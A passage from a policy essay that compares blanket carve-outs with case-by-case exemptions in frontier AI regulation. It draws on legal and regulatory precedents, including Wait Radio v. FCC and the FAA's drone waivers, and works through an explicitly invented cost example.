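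Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A carve-out can be detailed, though critics often call carve-outs crude. It could exempt only models that handle nothing but protein sequences, run on the developer's own servers and pass a stated screening test. An official could also decide an individual application by looking at a single number. The more important difference is timing, because a reviewer can use facts that nobody had when the legislature wrote the law. This is a big advantage in frontier AI because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a measure that picks out the right models now may work less well in a year. But new facts only help a reviewer who has reliable tests, and few exist for dangerous abilities.

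A mistaken carve-out can also last a long time, because nobody has to apply for it and so nobody has a reason to review it. In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships' discharges from its water pollution rules. An official later explained that the agency hadn't thought the area important. According to Coglianese and colleagues, ships then emptied ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades and brought in zebra mussels, which clog drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. If each shipping company had needed an exemption with an expiry date, the agency would have had to keep checking what the ships discharged.

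Even when officials review each request individually, they can stop checking whether an exemption is justified. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, regulators routinely granted exemptions from tests of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. They approved some of these exemptions days before the accident, and according to Coglianese and colleagues, such exemptions appear to have contributed to it. If reviewers approve nearly everything, an individual procedure is no more accurate than a carve-out and costs more to run.

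### The safety valve

In 1967, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to let WAIT, a Chicago AM station, broadcast at night. AM signals travel much farther after dark, and the FCC reserved WAIT's frequency at night for stations in Texas, so that people in remote areas with no local station could hear them. WAIT asked for a waiver and offered to build an antenna that would point its signal away from those areas. The FCC returned the application as unacceptable, partly because the plan would break the rule.

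In *Wait Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent the case back to the agency. The court pointed out that every waiver request involves breaking a rule, so an agency can't refuse one for that reason. An agency may set a high standard and require the applicant to state which facts justify special treatment. But it must take a "hard look" at a clear application backed by data, because a rule that serves the public in general may not do so in a particular case.

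The court also argued that a limited "safety valve" lets an agency enforce the rest of the rule more strictly. This seems plausible for AI, because developers of harmless models who can't get an exemption will lobby to weaken the rule for everyone. Opposition did raise the revenue threshold in California's SB 53. But a safety valve can also keep a bad rule in place by relieving the companies most likely to complain about it, as happened with fuel allocation in the 1970s. The court offered no evidence on which effect is larger.

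Under the decision, an agency shouldn't let waivers undermine the rule, and it should grant them only under a stated standard, preferably one set out in a separate rule. The decision concerned an agency's waivers from its own regulations, so it wouldn't oblige a state legislature to put an exemption in an AI statute.

Judge Danaher dissented because he thought the FCC had already looked hard enough at WAIT's application. WAIT's own application showed that the station would cause interference across about 70,700 square miles, where nearly 2.2 million people lived. More than 25 AM stations already served Chicago. His objection matters because an agency that must write a careful answer to every weak application has less time for the good ones. An AI regulator could save time by publishing a list of required test results and returning any application that lacks them.

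### Time, influence and lawyers

A developer can calculate before training whether its model will be below a compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues think this predictability helps explain why legislators use such imperfect measures. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer applying for an exemption has to wait for a decision. The decision on the first driverless delivery vehicle took more than fifteen months, and a frontier model could be out of date after that long.

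After the decision, though, the developer knows whether it is exempt. Self-determined exemptions are less predictable, because the developer may learn only years later that a court considers its claim unreasonable. Predictable criteria also help people who want to avoid the rule. The Clean Air Act exempted existing industrial plants from some requirements, which encouraged owners to keep old plants running instead of building cleaner ones. An AI developer could likewise keep its training run just under a threshold and make the model more capable at run time.

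Carve-outs treat everyone who meets the criteria alike. This prevents favouritism, but two models with the same training computation are treated the same even if only one is dangerous. Individual review can distinguish between them, but it can also treat two equally safe developers differently, which is why the D.C. Circuit wanted agencies to follow a stated standard.

Companies lobby for both kinds of exemption. Coglianese and colleagues remark that a company's ideal rule is often one that binds its competitors but not itself. A company that fails to change a general rule can try again in private by seeking a waiver. The investor Carl Icahn, for example, reportedly tried and failed to get a renewable fuel requirement changed, and in 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency gave a refinery he owned a hardship waiver. But a waiver for one company gives its competitors a reason to object, which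 they don't have when a carve-out frees the whole industry, as the one for hydraulic fracturing did.

Individual exemptions favour companies that can afford lawyers and test engineers. Brundage and colleagues worry that some small start-ups couldn't manage even a basic audit and might decide not to launch a product. Applying for an exemption could deter them in the same way. The regulator can help by publishing sample applications and running standard tests itself, but large companies will still have an advantage in doubtful cases because they can hire specialists that small companies can't afford.

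### An invented example with fifty models

The numbers in this example are invented. A law covers 50 models, of which 5 are dangerous and 45 are harmless. Compliance makes a dangerous model safe, so money spent on that isn't wasted. For a harmless model, compliance costs $10 million and achieves nothing. If the law exempts no models, all 5 dangerous ones must comply, but developers waste $450 million on the harmless ones.

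Now suppose the legislature carves out 20 models, perhaps by raising the compute threshold, and one of the 20 is dangerous. Covering the remaining 26 harmless models costs $260 million, and the law misses one dangerous model.

Suppose instead that the developers of those 20 models have to apply, at a cost of $2 million each. Reviewers exempt 95% of the harmless models and wrongly exempt 10% of the dangerous ones. The costs are:

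- $40 million for 20 applications
- $9.5 million for the harmless applicants that reviewers turn down (19 × 5% × $10 million)
- $260 million for the 26 harmless models whose developers don't apply

The total comes to $309.5 million, and reviewers miss 0.1 dangerous models on average. Review costs $49.5 million more than the carve-out and misses 0.9 fewer models, so it is worthwhile if the expected damage from each missed model is more than $49.5 million ÷ 0.9, or $55 million. A missed model would reach that threshold if it had a 5.5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the amount in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

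There is also an upper limit. Compared with exempting nobody, review saves $140.5 million but misses 0.1 models, so if missing one costs more than about $1.4 billion, the law shouldn't exempt any. A biological risk could easily exceed that, since even a 1% chance of contributing to a $200 billion epidemic costs $2 billion on average. A reviewer might be accurate enough to excuse developers from the cyberattack tests but not from the biological ones.

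### Who applies

So far, only one of the five dangerous models was among the applicants. But a public procedure is normally open to every developer, so the other four may apply too. If all five do, reviewers who wrongly exempt 10% of dangerous models would miss 0.5 on average. If they wrongly exempt more than 20%, they would miss more than one on average, and review would be both less safe and more expensive than the carve-out.

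Harmless models outside the carve-out can apply as well, however, and this helps the case for review a great deal.

| Design | Cost | Dangerous models missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No exemptions | $450 million | 0 |
| Carve-out for 20 models | $260 million | 1 |
| Those 20 apply | $309.5 million | 0.1 |
| Those 20 and the other 4 dangerous models apply | $317.5 million | 0.5 |
| All 50 apply | $122.5 million | 0.5 |

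If all 50 apply, review is cheaper than the carve-out and misses fewer dangerous models. Even if reviewers wrongly exempted 30% of the dangerous models, missing 1.5, review would save $137.5 million. The carve-out would then be better only if missing a dangerous model cost more than $275 million. But reviewers may well make more mistakes with 50 applications than with 20 unless the agency hires more staff.

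The price of applying affects who applies. If applying costs $2 million and an exemption would save a developer $10 million, the developer gains by applying only if its chance of success is above 20%. If reviewers catch 90% of dangerous models, a developer that knows its model is dangerous would lose $1 million on average by applying. Developers therefore submit fewer dangerous models when reviewers are more careful.

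This works less well if the developer doesn't know that its model is dangerous. It also fails when the exemption is worth much more than $10 million. A company that expects the required tests to delay a profitable release might gain $100 million by avoiding them, and would apply even with a 3% chance of success.

An individual exemption is useless when applying for it costs more than complying with the duty. Nobody would spend $2 million applying for an exemption from a transparency report that costs $100,000 to write. If a cheap duty achieves nothing when applied to some group of developers, the legislature should carve out the whole group.

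Nobody knows how often real AI reviewers would wrongly exempt a dangerous model. A regulator could test its reviewers with applications for models that researchers had trained to hide a dangerous ability, but it would need many such models. If 2 of 20 got through, the estimated error rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. The regulator couldn't tell whether the true rate was above 20%, the point beyond which the carve-out misses fewer dangerous models.

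### A threshold with a quick way out

Legislators can also combine the designs. Brundage and colleagues discuss "triaging", in which technically knowledgeable regulators can "grant exemptions rapidly" from an audit requirement. A broad threshold would cover many models at first, and the regulator would then release the ones that plainly don't need an audit. Brundage and colleagues think this could reduce the total number of errors, though they expect any method to be somewhat imprecise.

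A quick decision has to rest on a short file. The developer might submit its model's test scores alongside those of a stronger model that anyone can already download. That would suit a general-purpose model well behind the frontier, but not the hypothetical biology developer's model, whose low scores on general tests would show little about its dangers. Unusual cases should go to full review.

In the 50-model example, suppose a quick check costs $100,000 per model and frees 25 of the 45 harmless ones, while the other models go to full review. If the check never frees a dangerous model, the total cost falls from $122.5 million to $65 million, and reviewers still miss 0.5 dangerous models on average.

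But if the quick check also wrongly exempts 10% of the dangerous models, each dangerous model has two chances to get through, and the average number missed rises to 0.95. The check saves $58.5 million but lets through 0.45 more dangerous models on average, so it is worth having only if a missed model costs less than $130 million. The official doing the quick check should therefore exempt only the clearest cases, even if this sends many harmless models to full review.

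A quick exit also doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. For those, the regulator needs the power to bring in individual models, as the European Commission can. Regulators could also set several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular risks, and cover any model that passes at least one, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

### From drone waivers to a drone rule

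A regulator can also start with individual exemptions and use what it learns from them to write a general rule. The FAA is trying to do this with drones. Its Part 107 rules for small drones normally require the pilot to keep the drone in sight, but an operator can get a waiver by showing that its alternative is just as safe. Companies that want to deliver parcels or inspect long pipelines need to fly out of sight every day, and case-by-case exemptions greatly limited this kind of business, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026).

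The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine. It would replace individual permission to depart from the rule with requirements for every operator, such as those on detecting and avoiding other aircraft, remote identification and operator certification. Unlike a plain exemption from the duty to keep drones in sight, the proposed rule would impose other protections in place of that duty.

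The change has been slow. Congress told the FAA in 2024 to publish a proposal by that September, and the agency published it on 7 August 2025, eleven months late. A presidential order in June 2025 had called for a final rule by 1 February 2026, but the FAA missed that date too, after a government shutdown and a decision to take more comments until 11 February. The final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the statutory deadline is 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

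This is difficult partly because a waiver puts conditions only on the operator who asked for it, while a general rule can give duties to other people. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones in some places. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first-round comments concerned these right-of-way provisions. The safety record of drones flying under waivers can't settle that dispute, because those waivers didn't require other pilots to give way.

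The record is also weak evidence about what would happen with many more drones in the sky. AI exemptions would have the same problem. Ten exempt models that a regulator watches closely may cause no harm, but if a general rule exempted two hundred, an attacker could look for the one with the weakest safeguards.

The other difficulty is deciding how specific to be. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, said the department took its time partly because it didn't want to lock itself into today's technology, and that it didn't want to protect companies already in the market. At the same event, Keller Cliffton, head of the drone delivery company Zipline, argued that investors need certainty about the rules.

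An AI regulator would have to make the same choice. Suppose it exempts fifteen protein-design models on nearly identical terms, requiring each developer to run the model on its own servers, check its customers and screen the output for toxins. The regulator could write those terms into a carve-out, and the sixteenth developer would only have to show that it meets them. By then the regulator would have evidence that the legislature lacked at the start, so a sound rule would be easier to write. But if the rule required the screening program that the first fifteen developers used, a newcomer with a better one couldn't qualify. A rule that set how many toxins a program must catch would avoid this problem, and the regulator could still hear individual applications from developers whose methods didn't fit.

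The regulator would also have to keep testing models in the exempt class, because their developers would no longer submit new evidence to renew individual exemptions. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to change a threshold's number and also replace the measure it uses. For the protein models, that could mean replacing the list of toxins with a different kind of test once models can design toxins that aren't on any list.
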